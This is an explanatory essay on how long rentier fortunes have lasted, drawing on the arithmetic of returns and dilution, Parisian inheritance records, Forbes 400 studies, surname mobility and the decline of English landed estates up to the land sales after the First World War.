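# How long passive wealth has lasted without work or political power

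## What a rentier is, and the arithmetic of living on returns

A rentier lives on income from owning assets, not from current work or from managing those assets. The income may be rent from land and houses, interest on loans, or dividends from shares. The word is French and comes from *rente*, which means a regular income from property and also a government bond. Every such income depends on a passive claim, a legal right to money that requires no work from its holder.

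Landed aristocrats, bondholders, absentee landlords and deposed rulers on pensions have all lived this way. Colleges, monasteries and charities do something similar through an endowment, a stock of assets whose returns pay for a stated purpose. Some of these incomes lasted for centuries and others ended within a lifetime.

People are again asking how long such incomes last because some expect AI to take over most of the work humans now do for pay. On that view, people could live indefinitely on the returns from an economy that AI runs.

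### Work, management and political power

Discussions of rentiers often fail to distinguish between doing no work, not managing the assets, and having no political power. The definition above covers only the first two, since a person can live entirely on rents and also sit in the parliament that decides how to tax those rents.

An English landed peer in the eighteenth century did no paid work, and a steward handled much of the daily business of his estate, but he sat in the House of Lords by right of birth. Absentee owners, who lived away from their property and left others to run it, were less involved in management but could still hold political power. Some owners of Caribbean plantations, for example, lived in Britain and sat in the House of Commons. Bondholders had the least to manage. A member of Amsterdam's ruling families might lend to the government he helped to run, while a widow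 with the same bond had no say in it. Rulers who gave up a throne in return for a stipend probably come closest to living without work, management or power, though many of them kept connections that an ordinary pensioner lacks.

Most aristocracies held political power for centuries, so their long survival is weak evidence about owners without it. A class that writes the property law, staffs the courts and votes on the taxes is less likely to lose its land than a class that only owns it. Historians have long treated politics as a source of wealth. *From the Present to the Past* (Béguin, 2017) lists "political distribution" among their usual explanations for the concentration of wealth in early modern Europe, along with inheritance systems, marriage strategies and the market in property. The informative cases are therefore those where people held property without political power.

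### What it means for a claim to last

A claim has absolute durability if it still buys what it used to buy, and relative durability if it keeps its share of total wealth or income. If a family's income buys the same goods after a hundred years while everyone else's income has grown by 2% a year, the family's income relative to other people's has fallen to about a seventh of what it was. Economists call this dilution, meaning that an owner's share falls because other people's wealth grows faster, with nothing taken away. The other way to lose share is expropriation, in which a state or a stronger group takes property for less than its value.

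Even someone who just wants to live comfortably has to consider how their fortune compares with other people's incomes, because the price of some things depends on what other people earn. Rich households in the nineteenth century spent heavily on servants, so *The End of the Rentiers* (Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, 2017) measures a Parisian fortune by the number of workers' yearly incomes it could pay for. The price of land in a capital city also depends on what others earn, and so, presumably, does the price of political influence.

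A second distinction is between nominal and real claims. A nominal claim is a right to a fixed sum of money, such as the interest on an ordinary bond. If prices rise by 2% a year, a perpetual payment of 100 loses half its purchasing power in 35 years, even if the debtor never misses a payment. Land and shares are real claims, because rents and profits can rise with prices. But the contract matters more than the asset. A landlord who lets a field for 99 years at a fixed money rent holds a nominal claim until the lease ends.

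The real return on an asset is its nominal return minus inflation. Tax authorities usually tax the nominal return, so the tax can take a large share of the real return. A bond that pays 5% when inflation is 3% has a real return of about 2%. A 30% tax on the full 5% takes 1.5 percentage points, leaving a real return of about 0.5% before the owner spends anything.

### How fast a fortune grows or shrinks

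A fortune's real growth rate is its real return minus taxes, fees and spending, each expressed as a percentage of the fortune per year. The investment manager Robert C. Jones (2015) writes nearly the same relation as a product, *r* × (1 − *t*) × (1 − *c*), where *r* is the return, *t* is the tax rate on the income and *c* is the share of after-tax income that the owner consumes.

Suppose a fortune earns a real return of 5% a year. If 1.5 percentage points go to taxes, 0.5 to fees, and 2.5 to the family's spending, the fortune still grows by 0.5% a year in absolute terms.

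If the economy grows by 2% a year, the fortune's share of it shrinks by 1.5% a year. At that rate the share halves in about 46 years. This half-life is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the yearly rate of decline (0.015). After roughly 140 years the family has an eighth of the share it started with, even without a theft, a crash or a foolish heir.

If every heir has two children and marries someone without property, the number of heirs doubles every 30 years, or grows by about 2.3% a year. The fortune grows by only 0.5% a year, so wealth per heir falls by about 1.8% a year and halves in about 38 years. This is an absolute loss, since each heir can buy less than a grandparent could. Relative to the growing economy, wealth per heir falls by about 3.8% a year and halves in only 18 years.

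The French economist Thomas Piketty writes in Crooked Timber's *Capital, Predistribution and Redistribution* (2016) that for a family's wealth to keep pace with the economy, the family has to reinvest a fraction *g*/*r* of its capital income, where *g* is the economy's growth rate and *r* is the return on capital. With a return of 5% and growth of 1%, the family has to reinvest a fifth of that income and can spend the rest indefinitely. With a return of 4% and growth of 2%, it has to reinvest half.

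A family can live on its returns and keep its relative place only if the return on its wealth exceeds the growth rate, which is Piketty's condition *r* > *g*. If the two are equal, the family must reinvest everything to keep its place and has nothing to live on. If the return is lower, its share falls even if it spends nothing.

The condition is much weaker than popular accounts suggest, as Piketty himself points out. In a standard model where all families are identical, the return settles at *r* = *θ* + *γg*, where *θ* measures how impatient people are and *γ* measures how strongly they prefer steady to uneven consumption. With *θ* at 3%, *γ* at 2 and *g* at 1%, the return is 5%. It stays above growth permanently, yet every family continues to own an equal share of the capital. The gap between *r* and *g* produces diverging fortunes only when families start unequal, or differ in what they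 save and earn.

The gap *r* − *g* is also an upper limit. A 2015 post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog, shows that an owner's wealth grows at this rate relative to a worker's wage if the owner earns a riskless *r* and reinvests all of it. Actual owners, the post notes, face risk, divide their fortunes among descendants and spend part of them, and a rentier by definition has to spend.

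After taxes and fees, the family in the example earns a net return of 3%. To keep its share, it has to reinvest 2% of its wealth each year, which leaves 1% to spend, down from 2.5%. On a fortune of 10 million, that is 100,000 a year instead of 250,000. If the family also wants each of its growing number of heirs to keep the same relative position, the fortune must grow by 4.3% a year, which is impossible at a net return of 3% even if the family spends nothing.

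This arithmetic depends on disputed inputs. Arnott and Bernstein (2015), for instance, argue that rich families dissipate their wealth, so dynasties do not grow ever richer as *r* > *g* might suggest. The 5% return is also a round number rather than a measured return to passive investors.

### The chance of losing everything

So far the fortune has shrunk or grown smoothly, but a revolution, default or confiscation can also destroy a claim all at once. The hazard rate, *h*, is the chance per year that a surviving claim is destroyed. If *h* is constant, the fraction of claims that survive *T* years is e^(−*hT*).

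A hazard of 1% a year destroys half of all such claims in about 69 years, though few people would notice it within their own lifetime. After a century 37% are left, and after three centuries 5%. Someone who studies the fifty survivors out of a thousand will find three hundred years of unbroken payments in every case and may well conclude that the claims were safe. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging how safe something was from only the cases that survived.

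The hazard adds to the dilution. If a claim's share shrinks by 1.5% a year and the claim also faces a 1% annual hazard, its expected share falls by 2.5% a year and halves in about 28 years.

To have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, a claim must face a hazard of only about one in 9,500 per year. If the hazard is constant and above zero, the claim has no chance of lasting for ever. It has some chance only if the hazard keeps falling fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite sum.

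A constant hazard is a simplification. Real hazards cluster. A revolution destroys thousands of claims in the same year, so an owner gains little by spreading wealth over many assets in one country. Claims also differ in their risk, which raises the share that survives over long periods. Suppose half of all claims face an annual hazard of 0.2% and half face 1.8%, an average of 1%. After 200 years about 35% survive, against 14% if every claim had faced exactly 1%, and nearly all the survivors come from the safer half. A long record of payment is therefore some evidence that a particular claim was safe, but much weaker evidence that claims of that general type are safe.

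### Paris before the First World War

Late nineteenth-century Paris was very favourable to rentiers. In *Inherited vs self-made wealth*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2014) studied inheritance records from 1872 to 1927 and found that rentiers made up about 10% of Parisians and owned 70% of the city's wealth. They argue that such a society thrives when returns exceed growth, for example when returns are 4% and growth is 2%.

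The records are unusually good because France introduced an estate tax in 1791 that applied at every level of wealth, and heirs had to file a return however small the estate. Heirs had little incentive to cheat, since the rates stayed low until the interwar years and filing was an easy way to register title to the property. This explanation comes from *Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth* (Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal, 2011), a working paper for the same study that extends the series to 1937.

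Under French marriage law, each spouse by default remained sole owner of whatever they had inherited, while the couple owned in common what they acquired after the wedding. When one spouse died, the two kinds of property had to be separated before the heirs could divide the estate. The file for a married person therefore contains both their wealth at death and the value of the inheritances they had received, often decades earlier.

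Piketty and colleagues calculate what the inheritance would have been worth at death if the heir had reinvested every return. An heir who died with less than that had consumed more than his or her earnings from work and counts as a rentier, while everyone else counts as a saver. In their example, a man inherits €400,000 at age 30 and owns €900,000 at 60. At 4%, the inheritance would have grown to €1,328,000, so he is a rentier even though his fortune has more than doubled.

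This definition differs from everyday usage. As Piketty and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper, people usually call someone a rentier when their income from capital is much larger than their income from work. The definition here includes heirs who had jobs, and the working paper states that it is not known which of the rentiers worked. It excludes a founder who retires on his business's dividends, because he inherited nothing. The two definitions probably overlap a great deal among the richest people. In 1912, rentiers made up about a quarter of the middle class (the 40% of people just above the median in wealth) and over 70% of the richest 1%.

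The division between rentiers and savers does not depend much on the assumed return. When Piketty and colleagues lowered it from 5% to 3%, the rentiers' share of wealth fell by only 5 to 10 percentage points, because few people were close to the dividing line. Inheritance, with all its accumulated returns, equaled between a quarter and a third of savers' final wealth, but three or four times rentiers' final wealth. An heir could reach a ratio that high without spending the original capital. Thirty years at 4% multiplies a sum by 3.3, so an heir who spent all the returns and passed on the original capital would have a ratio of 3.3. The typical Parisian rentier seems to have done roughly this.

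In 1912 the average estate in the top 1% was worth 2.4 million francs. At a 4% return, it yielded about 100,000 francs a year, a hundred times the average income from work. The best-paid 1% of workers earned less than ten times that average. Piketty and colleagues calculate that before the First World War, top rentiers left their heirs enough to live at the same multiple of wages as they had themselves.

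Nearly every term in the growth formula favoured these people. France had no general income tax before 1914, the top rates on estates were below 5%, and there was almost no inflation. Their portfolios were also easy to hold without managing anything. About a third was real estate, and most of the rest was a broad mix of shares, company bonds and government bonds. Foreign securities made up a fifth of all assets by 1912.

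Piketty and colleagues consider an heir at the middle of the top 1% who received 530,000 francs in 1852. To leave her own heir at the same rank in 1882, she needed 959,000 francs, so her wealth had to grow about 2% a year. Rising asset prices supplied 0.9 points of that growth. Her wealth also yielded an income of 4.5% a year, and she had to save 22% of that income to make up the remaining point or so. She could spend the rest, which was enough to pay nearly 38 average workers for a year. In this data, the return including capital gains exceeded wage growth in 93% of the years before 1913.

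The calculation that top rentiers reproduced their position covers only people who died in the top 1%. It excludes heirs who spent their fortunes, and those who died with nothing can't be identified as rentiers because they left no estate. The finding shows that a simple programme of saving was enough to preserve a large fortune, but not what proportion of heirs followed one.

Parisian rentiers had political power as a class, though only the men could vote and stand for parliament. French women gained the vote only in 1944. According to the working paper, husbands and wives brought about equal amounts of inherited property to their marriages, so a great deal of wealth was safe in the hands of people with no political rights. But male voters and legislators, including some of these women's husbands and brothers, made the laws that protected it.

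Between 1912 and 1927, consumer prices in France rose almost sixfold, while house and share prices rose less than threefold. The average Parisian estate fell from about 120 years of average earnings before the First World War to 30 to 40 years in the interwar period. Top rentiers were slow to cut their spending. Piketty and colleagues estimate that those who died between 1922 and 1937 had spent around 80 times average earnings a year, and left their heirs barely enough to spend 20 to 30 times average earnings. From 1914 to 1986, returns exceeded wage growth in only 43% of years.

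Over the longer run, wealth in Paris kept its purchasing power but fell relative to wages. Piketty and colleagues show that the average estate in 1957 would buy roughly what the average estate had bought in 1842, but real wages had risen 6.7-fold. These are averages across everyone who died in each year, so they do not show whether particular families kept their wealth. For someone in the middle of the top 1%, yearly income from capital was worth about 40 workers' incomes in the 1870s but fewer than two, before tax, after the Second World War.

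## How family fortunes shrink across generations

Economists have also followed particular families, through rich lists, probate records and surnames, and they disagree about how long a fortune lasts.

### Spending, heirs and failed investments

A family that spends more than its net return has to sell assets to cover the difference. Suppose it owns 10 million and earns 3% a year after inflation, taxes and fees. If it spends 5% of its remaining wealth each year, the fortune shrinks by 2% a year and takes about 35 years to halve. If it instead spends a fixed 500,000 a year, the same as 5% in the first year, the money runs out in about 31 years. The danger is easy to miss because the family still owns 6.3 million after 15 years.

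In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) expect division among heirs to roughly halve a fortune each generation. Like the earlier example of a growing family, this assumes that heirs marry people without property. If heirs marry people as rich as themselves, as Parisian couples typically did, and each couple has two children, each new couple is as rich as their parents were. A wealthy class whose members marry each other can therefore avoid most of this loss as long as its families stay small.

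An owner with most of the fortune in one company can also lose it in a few bad years. Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, estimates that the largest American fortunes swing by about 27% a year for reasons particular to each owner. Such swings hurt the typical family even when the average return is good, because a fortune that falls by half must then double to recover. In the standard model of random growth, the median fortune grows more slowly than the mean by half the squared volatility, which is 3.6 percentage points a year here, so after 30 years the median is a third of the mean. A broad portfolio removes most of this risk, so rentiers face less of it than founders and heirs who keep the family firm.

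Arnott and colleagues list ten drains on a fortune, including fees, taxes, lawsuits and charity. If each costs 1% a year, a real return of 5% becomes a loss of 5%, and the fortune halves every 14 years. But the 1% is their assumption, and the list counts some things twice. For example, it includes low investment returns, although the calculation already starts from a return of 5%.

### Primogeniture, entail and strict settlement

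English landowners limited the division of their estates by giving nearly all the land to one child. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherited the land if his father left no will, and this remained the legal default until the 1920s. An extravagant heir could still sell the land unless it was entailed. An entail fixed the line of descent and barred each holder from selling the land or leaving it to anyone else. By the late fifteenth century, however, lawyers had found a way to break entails with collusive lawsuits.

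From the mid-seventeenth century, landed families relied on the strict settlement. A father and his eldest son signed a deed, often when the son married, that made the son a tenant for life. The land would then go to the son's own eldest son, who was not yet born. A life tenant collected the rents but had little power to sell. When the grandson turned 21, he and his father could together break the settlement. The father usually offered him an immediate income if he agreed to sign a new one that made him a life tenant too. Each deed tied up the estate for only about a generation, unlike a perpetual trust, but families could keep renewing it.

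The same deeds provided an annual income for the widow and lump sums, called portions, for daughters and younger sons. Owners often mortgaged the estate to pay the portions. Suppose an estate earns 10,000 a year in rent, and each generation borrows 30,000 at 4% for portions and repays nothing. After three generations, the owner pays 3,600 a year in interest and keeps 6,400. If rents then fall by a quarter, his income drops by 39%, to 3,900.

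A life tenant might have no right to sell land to clear debt unless the deed allowed it or Parliament passed a private act for him. The Settled Land Act of 1882 gave life tenants a general power of sale, and many used it over the following decades to put English estates on the market.

These arrangements preserved estates better than descendants' incomes. One son in each generation lived on the rents, while his younger brothers got a portion and often a career in the church, the army or the law. A family that held the same land for 300 years may therefore have had hundreds of descendants who could not live on its rents.

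### The richest Americans

Since 1982, *Forbes* magazine has published a yearly list of the 400 richest Americans. Arnott and colleagues found that only 34 of the people on the first list were still there in 2014. When they also counted relatives, identified mainly by surname, 69 of the original 297 families remained, with 39% of the list's wealth. On average across all starting years, the families on a given list owned less than half of the list's total wealth 23 years later.

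The families on the 1982 list seem to have grown richer on average, even by the figures of Arnott and colleagues, who conclude that the rich get poorer. They estimate that the average fortune on that list grew about sixfold over 32 years, after spending and taxes but before inflation. Prices rose about 2.5-fold over the same period, and nominal GDP per head roughly quadrupled. The wealth needed to join the list rose about eightfold after inflation, so a family could become richer and still drop off. These families therefore gained on the average American while losing ground to newer billionaires. The estimate excludes any losses after a family leaves the list.

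The families' wealth still grew by only 5.9% a year before inflation. An investor who put 60% in American shares and 40% in bonds, spent nothing and paid no tax would have earned about 11% a year, enough to multiply the money 28-fold. The gap of 5 percentage points combines spending, taxes, gifts and poor investments, and Arnott and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed.

Their figures suggest that older fortunes shrank much faster. The fortunes of the ten richest families of 1918 fell 5.3% a year relative to GDP per head until the families disappeared from the lists, a half-life of 13 years. But anyone chosen for being at the top in one year is likely to fall afterwards, because good luck helped put them there.

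Estimates of how much a family fortune has shrunk also depend on whose wealth is counted. Arnott and colleagues report a 97% relative decline for the Rockefellers by comparing John D. Rockefeller's fortune in 1918 with that of his grandson David in 2014. David was the only Rockefeller still on the Forbes 400 list, down from thirteen in 1982, and the comparison leaves out whatever the others and their heirs still owned below the list's threshold. The du Ponts went from 25 places in 1982 to none from 1999, but 25 heirs could each fall just short and still own an enormous fortune between them. Division leaves each heir with less to live on, but it does not mean that the family as a whole has lost its fortune.

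*The enduring importance of family wealth* (Korom, Lutter and Beckert, 2017) followed all 1,488 people who appeared on the Forbes 400 between 1982 and 2013. Heirs' share of the list fell from 58% to 33% over that period. Yet an heir's estimated yearly risk of dropping off was about 40% lower than that of a self-made person of similar age and wealth, in the same industry, with an equally old fortune. Heirs did tend to slide down the ranking, by about three places a year relative to the self-made.

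Much of that 40% depends on the statistical adjustments. The raw counts from Korom and colleagues imply that heirs dropped off at about 11% a year and self-made people at about 13%, so the heirs' rate was only about 15% lower. The adjustment for the age of the fortune probably matters a lot, because heirs tend to own older fortunes, which were generally more likely to drop off.

Many of these heirs were not rentiers either. Korom and colleagues think that continued control of family companies and good financial advice explain much of the persistence, though they don't have enough data to confirm this. *Forbes* reporters can value a stake in a company more easily than a diversified portfolio, so the list probably misses some of the most passive heirs.

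Tracking individuals rather than families also overstates turnover on the Forbes 400. When Apple co-founder Steve Jobs died in 2011, his wife, Laurene Powell Jobs, replaced him on the list, which looks like one exit and one entry even though the fortune stayed in the family. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, avoided this problem by grouping spouses, parents and children into dynasties. They ranked the top 200 dynasties by wealth per listed member from 1985 to 2020, and got similar results using total family wealth.

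The correlation between a dynasty's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to over 0.7 after 2010. Fewer new dynasties entered the top 50 and top 100. Fernholz and Hagler caution that *Forbes* may have become more accurate, and that more deaths in the early years may explain part of the change. Ranks can still change a lot with a correlation of 0.7. If it compounded every five years, only about 0.12 would remain after 30 years.

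In *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, Zheng (2019) tracked fortunes after they left the list of the 400 richest Americans, using other wealth estimates and property records. Over long periods, the fortunes of people who had been on the list grew by 6.3% a year, slightly faster than total American household wealth, which grew by 5.7%. Without newcomers, the top 400's share of the nation's wealth would have risen from 0.9% in 1986 to 1.1% in 2018, but it rose to 2.8%. Zheng attributes over 80% of the increase since 1986 to new entrants, and about half of the increase since 2006.

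Gomez gives newcomers a smaller role than Zheng does. Since 1983, newcomers have added 2.3% a year to the top 400's share, while the growth of existing fortunes has added 1.9%. The newcomers' contribution fell from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s, which fits the slower turnover that Fernholz and Hagler found. The two estimates differ partly because Gomez uses the yearly growth of whoever is on the list at the time, while Zheng keeps following the same people. New fortunes grow faster than old ones, so growth is always higher for the current list than for its former members. The published version of Gomez's study, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (2023), also separates the effects of death and population growth from other entries and exits, because people who leave the list by dying have not necessarily lost money.

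Zheng provides the most useful evidence on whether fortunes decay. As a group, old American fortunes held their share of national wealth for three decades while new ones overtook them. But a few huge successes can hide many failures in an average weighted by wealth. The period also included a long boom in shares and bonds, and many people in the data were founders still building their companies.

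### Surnames over many generations

Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, used rare surnames to follow families for five generations. They chose surnames with at most 40 bearers in the 1881 census and treated everyone with the same surname as one family, even where the exact descent was unknown. The study covers 18,869 people whose wealth at death appears in English and Welsh probate records.

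Economists measure how strongly wealth persists across generations with an elasticity, the percentage difference in children's wealth that goes with a 1% difference in their parents' wealth. In a longer draft of the study, Clark and Cummins report an elasticity of 0.43 to 0.50 when they compare fathers with their children, but about 0.74 for groups of rich surnames across generations.

At a persistence rate of 0.45, a family with 100 times the average wealth has 8 times the average in the next generation and 2.5 times in the one after. At 0.74, it has 30, 12, 6 and then 4 times the average over the next four generations. The wealth of people with the richest surnames fell at roughly this slower rate, from about 190 times typical wealth at death in 1858–87 to 3.6 times in 1999–2011.

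Clark and Cummins consider this decline very slow, and it is slower than the father-child figures predict. It is still ruinous for a rentier family, because the founding generation had many times the property it needed to live on, while an estate 3.6 times the typical size would probably not support anyone without work.

They explain the gap between the two elasticities by dividing wealth into social status, which children largely inherit, and luck, which they do not. A man who dies rich may have had ordinary status and very good luck, in which case his children's wealth is much lower. Averaging over hundreds of people with the same group of surnames cancels out the luck and leaves status, which fades slowly. In their model, status has an elasticity of about 0.72 and accounts for about 60% of the variation in wealth. The father-child elasticity should then be 0.72 × 0.6, or 0.43, which is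 what they found.

The model also fits more distant relatives. Clark and Cummins measured a wealth elasticity of 0.29 between grandfathers and grandchildren and 0.26 over three generations, close to the 0.31 and 0.23 that their model predicts. If wealth simply passed from father to child with an elasticity of 0.43, these figures would be about 0.19 and 0.08.

But an average over surnames also reflects anything else their bearers share, such as religion, region or ethnic origin. A group's advantage can persist while the families within it rise and fall, so 0.74 may overstate how persistent a particular family's wealth is. Rare names also die out. The number of rich and prosperous names in the sample fell from 181 to 139, and a line that had died out could not show a later loss. Many people left too little to go through probate, so Clark and Cummins had to estimate what they left. This problem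 seems minor, since they got an elasticity of 0.71 using only the proportion of people whose estates were probated.

In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2021), Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's tax records from 1427 and 2011. They estimated an earnings elasticity of about 0.04, which means that a surname with twice the earnings of another in 1427 had about 3% higher earnings in 2011. They found a stronger link for property, and signs that some surnames had stayed common in certain elite professions.

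Any link after almost 600 years is surprising, because even an elasticity of 0.74 per generation would fall below 0.01 after about twenty generations. But surnames track descent only loosely over so long a period, and the comparison can include only names that survived in Florence. A 3% advantage is also far too small to count as a surviving fortune.

### Assets, education and connections

In England, the top rate of inheritance tax was at most 4.1% for people who died in 1858–87 and averaged 69% for those who died in 1960–93, yet Clark and Cummins found little change in how well families kept their position. If families had kept it mainly by leaving assets, taxes that high should have pulled them towards the average much faster. Either the families avoided much of the tax, or they also passed on things the state could not tax, such as education and connections.

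The end of American slavery in 1865 provides a more direct test. It freed about four million people and erased the wealth that slaveholders had held in them. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different amounts of their wealth in slaves. By 1870 the larger slaveholders had lost substantially more. Their sons had almost caught up with the sons of the comparison families by 1900, and their grandsons caught up completely by 1940.

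A family could catch up with the comparison families without regaining its 1860 fortune, since those families may have declined too. The census stopped recording personal wealth after 1870, so the results for sons and grandsons are based on indirect measures.

Ager and colleagues suggest that marriage and ties to other elite families helped the planter families recover. They found less evidence that sons had inherited skills or a talent for business. The families still had some advantages, since many planters kept their land and white elites had regained control of Southern state governments by the late 1870s. Descendants of China's pre-revolutionary elite also did better than others after their families' property was confiscated, under a very different government.

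A slaveholder's son who recovered through marriage or his father's friends was relying on connections rather than the lost property. Many English heirs may also have owed their position partly to schooling and a profession. None of these studies can fully separate such advantages from inherited assets, because rich families usually had both. A family with only passive wealth and no useful education or connections would presumably have fallen towards the average faster than these elasticities suggest.

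## When growth moves to assets the owners do not hold

English landowners in the 1870s had property, schooling, connections and seats in Parliament. By 1939 they had lost much of their economic position, although no government had confiscated their estates. Farm prices fell, and most of the growth in the British economy came from industry, trade and cities, where many landowners owned little.

The Return of Owners of Land, an official survey from 1875, counted 972,836 owners in England and Wales outside London. The total encouraged the landed classes, according to Who Owns England's *A guide to Modern Domesdays* (2017), but 703,289 of the owners had less than an acre. Estates of over 10,000 acres covered a quarter of England, as the economic historian Eric L. Jones notes.

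Landowners also held many of the largest fortunes. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, collected the probate valuations of hereditary peers. In most years since the 1890s, the average peer's recorded wealth was several times the average for the richest 1% of the population. That 1% owned about 70% of the country's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. The valuations probably understate the peers' wealth, because they leave out family land under strict settlement.

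### Falling rents and fixed charges

From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought American grain to Britain at prices that many English farmers could not match. Landowners still dominated the House of Lords and could protect their title to the land, but Britain did not restore the protective grain duties it had given up in 1846, because urban voters wanted cheap bread.

Heblich, Redding and Zylberberg (2024) measured the effects in over 10,000 parishes in England and Wales between 1801 and 1901. Places well suited to wheat lost population and property value relative to other places, and spent more on poor relief. The study compares places, so it does not show how much any owner lost. Someone with land in both Norfolk and a growing city could have gained overall.

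Tenants who couldn't cover their costs asked for lower rents or gave up their farms. The average rent per acre fell by 29% between 1877 and 1901. On the Holkham estate in Norfolk it fell by 45% between 1873 and 1894, and the estate still struggled to find tenants. The price of farmland fell even further, by almost two-thirds in real terms between the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Buyers pay a smaller multiple of the annual rent when they expect rents to keep falling.

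Mortgage interest and payments to relatives were fixed in pounds, so an owner's costs did not fall in line with rents. Suppose an estate has a mortgage of £75,000 at 4% and owes relatives £1,500 a year. The table shows the owner's income if rents fall by the national average and if they fall as far as they did at Holkham.

| Pounds a year | Before | Rent down 29% | Rent down 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
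| Rent | 10,000 | 7,100 | 5,500 |
| Repairs, agent and local taxes | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Mortgage interest | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Payments to relatives | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Left for the owner | 4,000 | 1,100 | −500 |

A 29% fall in rent cuts the owner's net income by about 73%, because rent was 2.5 times net income before the fall. An owner with the same running costs but no mortgage or family charges would lose only 34%.

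The debt also magnifies the loss of capital. If the land is worth 30 years' rent at the start, the owner has £225,000 after subtracting the mortgage. If it later sells for 22 years of the lower rent, about £81,000 is left, a fall of 64%. The mortgage also rises from a quarter of the land's value to nearly half, so the lender may refuse to lend any more.

Consumer prices also fell for much of this period, which reduced the real losses of owners without debts but made it harder for indebted owners to pay their interest. Mortgage lenders and relatives with fixed incomes gained part of what the indebted owners lost.

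Some estates had thin margins even without a heavy mortgage. The Duke of Wellington's Stratfield Saye estate in Hampshire had an average income of £17,700 a year between 1893 and 1936, and an average surplus of £155. The dukes put more of their own money into the estate than they took out, and without that subsidy it would have lost about £392 a year. By the early 1930s, taxes, tithes and similar charges took more than half of its rent.

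### Why so few sold before 1910

Owners could have avoided much of this loss by selling land in the 1860s and buying shares. The law was one obstacle, since life tenants had no general power of sale until the Settled Land Act of 1882, when land was already losing value. Even then, as Rothery explains in *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* (2007), the proceeds belonged to the settlement, though the life tenant could choose how to reinvest them.

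But many smaller estates were probably not under settlement even before the depression, and large-scale sales began only around 1910, nearly thirty years after the Act. The law therefore can't explain most of the delay.

F. M. L. Thompson, the leading historian of these estates, thought that demand and returns mattered more. *Michael Thompson*, Daunton's (2020) memoir of him, summarises his argument that owners kept land because it gave them influence, and that cheaper transfers would not have persuaded them to sell. Thompson found that settlement had not stopped coal mining on the Duke of Northumberland's estates. After 1847 farm improvements there no longer paid, but the duke kept spending on them, partly out of a sense of responsibility.

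Once prices had fallen, owners who wanted to sell had trouble finding buyers. In 1885 the Duke of Marlborough, whose own estate was deep in debt, wrote that if there were any effective demand, "half the land of England would be in the market tomorrow".

Owners had also accepted a low return because land brought status and votes. If land pays 3% and other assets pay 4%, keeping an estate worth £300,000 costs £3,000 a year in lost income. That may have seemed a fair price while tenants voted as their landlord wished. The secret ballot of 1872 weakened landlords' influence over votes, as did giving most rural labourers the vote in 1884. The historian David Cannadine judges that by 1900 land had lost its political value and was becoming politically vulnerable.

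Outsiders also found it hard to invest in industrial firms. In the mid-nineteenth century most manufacturers were family businesses or partnerships that sold no shares to the public, and a landowner with no experience of trade had little basis for judging them. Railway shares and government bonds were easier to buy but gave their holders little claim on manufacturing profits. This explanation is weaker for the decades after 1890, when many more industrial companies listed their shares.

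### Owners who adapted

Some owners benefited from growth without having to move their money, mostly because their ancestors' land happened to be in the right place. A landlord with fields on the edge of London could let them to builders on long leases, collect a ground rent, and take back the land with its houses when the leases ended. The Duke of Westminster's family became enormously rich this way in Mayfair and Belgravia. Coal could also raise a landowner's income. Total rents on the Earl of Carnarvon's land at Shelford in Nottinghamshire rose from just over £10,000 in 1919 to £16,675 in 1924, as payments from a colliery there more than doubled.

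Marriage could bring in a fortune from outside farming. The next Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, heiress to an American railway fortune, in 1895, and her money helped save the estate. Such marriages could help individual families, but there were far fewer rich heiresses than indebted landowners.

Many more people could buy shares, though they usually had to sell land or save out of rents to do so. Carnarvon's heir had to pay death duties and reduce debts after he inherited in 1923. He turned the family's Highclere estate into a company, sold land and put part of the proceeds into shares and bonds. By 1936 the estate was 45% smaller, and its annual loss was half what it had been in 1929.

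Many of the gentry, the untitled landowners below the peerage, seem to have diversified. Rothery traced the wealth at death of 250 landowners from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire. They left an average of about £78,000 in personal wealth outside family settlements. He found no general decline between 1870 and 1935, which he attributes to a shift from land to safer investments.

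Rothery's figures may make the gentry look more secure than they were. They are not adjusted for inflation, and prices in the early 1930s were around 40% higher than in 1913, so the same sum bought less. He also selected families with genealogies in *Burke's Landed Gentry*, and his sources list the 1937 edition. If he chose families from that edition, his sample would leave out those that had already disappeared.

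The figures also exclude most family land. Rothery could see both settled and unsettled property for twelve landowners who died after 1926, and settled property made up 82% of their combined wealth. A family could therefore lose a great deal of wealth in land with little change in his main series.

### The sales after the First World War

Land prices recovered before the war, and government support for grain pushed them higher from 1917. Many owners finally sold, often to their own tenants. Historians have frequently repeated an estimate that a quarter of England changed hands in about four years, around 1918–21. England covers some 32 million acres, so that would be 8 million acres, or 2 million a year.

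Rothery gives the generally accepted figure for land sales between 1910 and 1921 as around 6 million acres. That is only 19% of England over twelve years, though it would be closer to a quarter of the farmland. He adds that the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner have questioned the accepted account of the sales, and that Thompson replied.

No official count of land sales could settle the matter. Hansard (1907), the record of parliamentary debates, records that the Board of Agriculture had no information on them, and the minister said much the same in Hansard (1928).

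Press estimates from the time conflict. *Land Boom*, an August 1919 newspaper report, quotes a London land expert who put sales at 100,000 acres a week and expected the year's total to reach about £20 million. If the weekly rate had lasted all year, buyers would have paid less than £4 an acre. Yet MK Heritage's *The Wakefield Estate December 4th 1920 Short Summary of Lots* lists a 230-acre farm that sold for £6,250, or £27 an acre. At that price, £20 million would have bought about 740,000 acres. The expert was talking about British land, so cheap Scottish moorland may account for part of the gap, but that moorland would not count towards a quarter of England.

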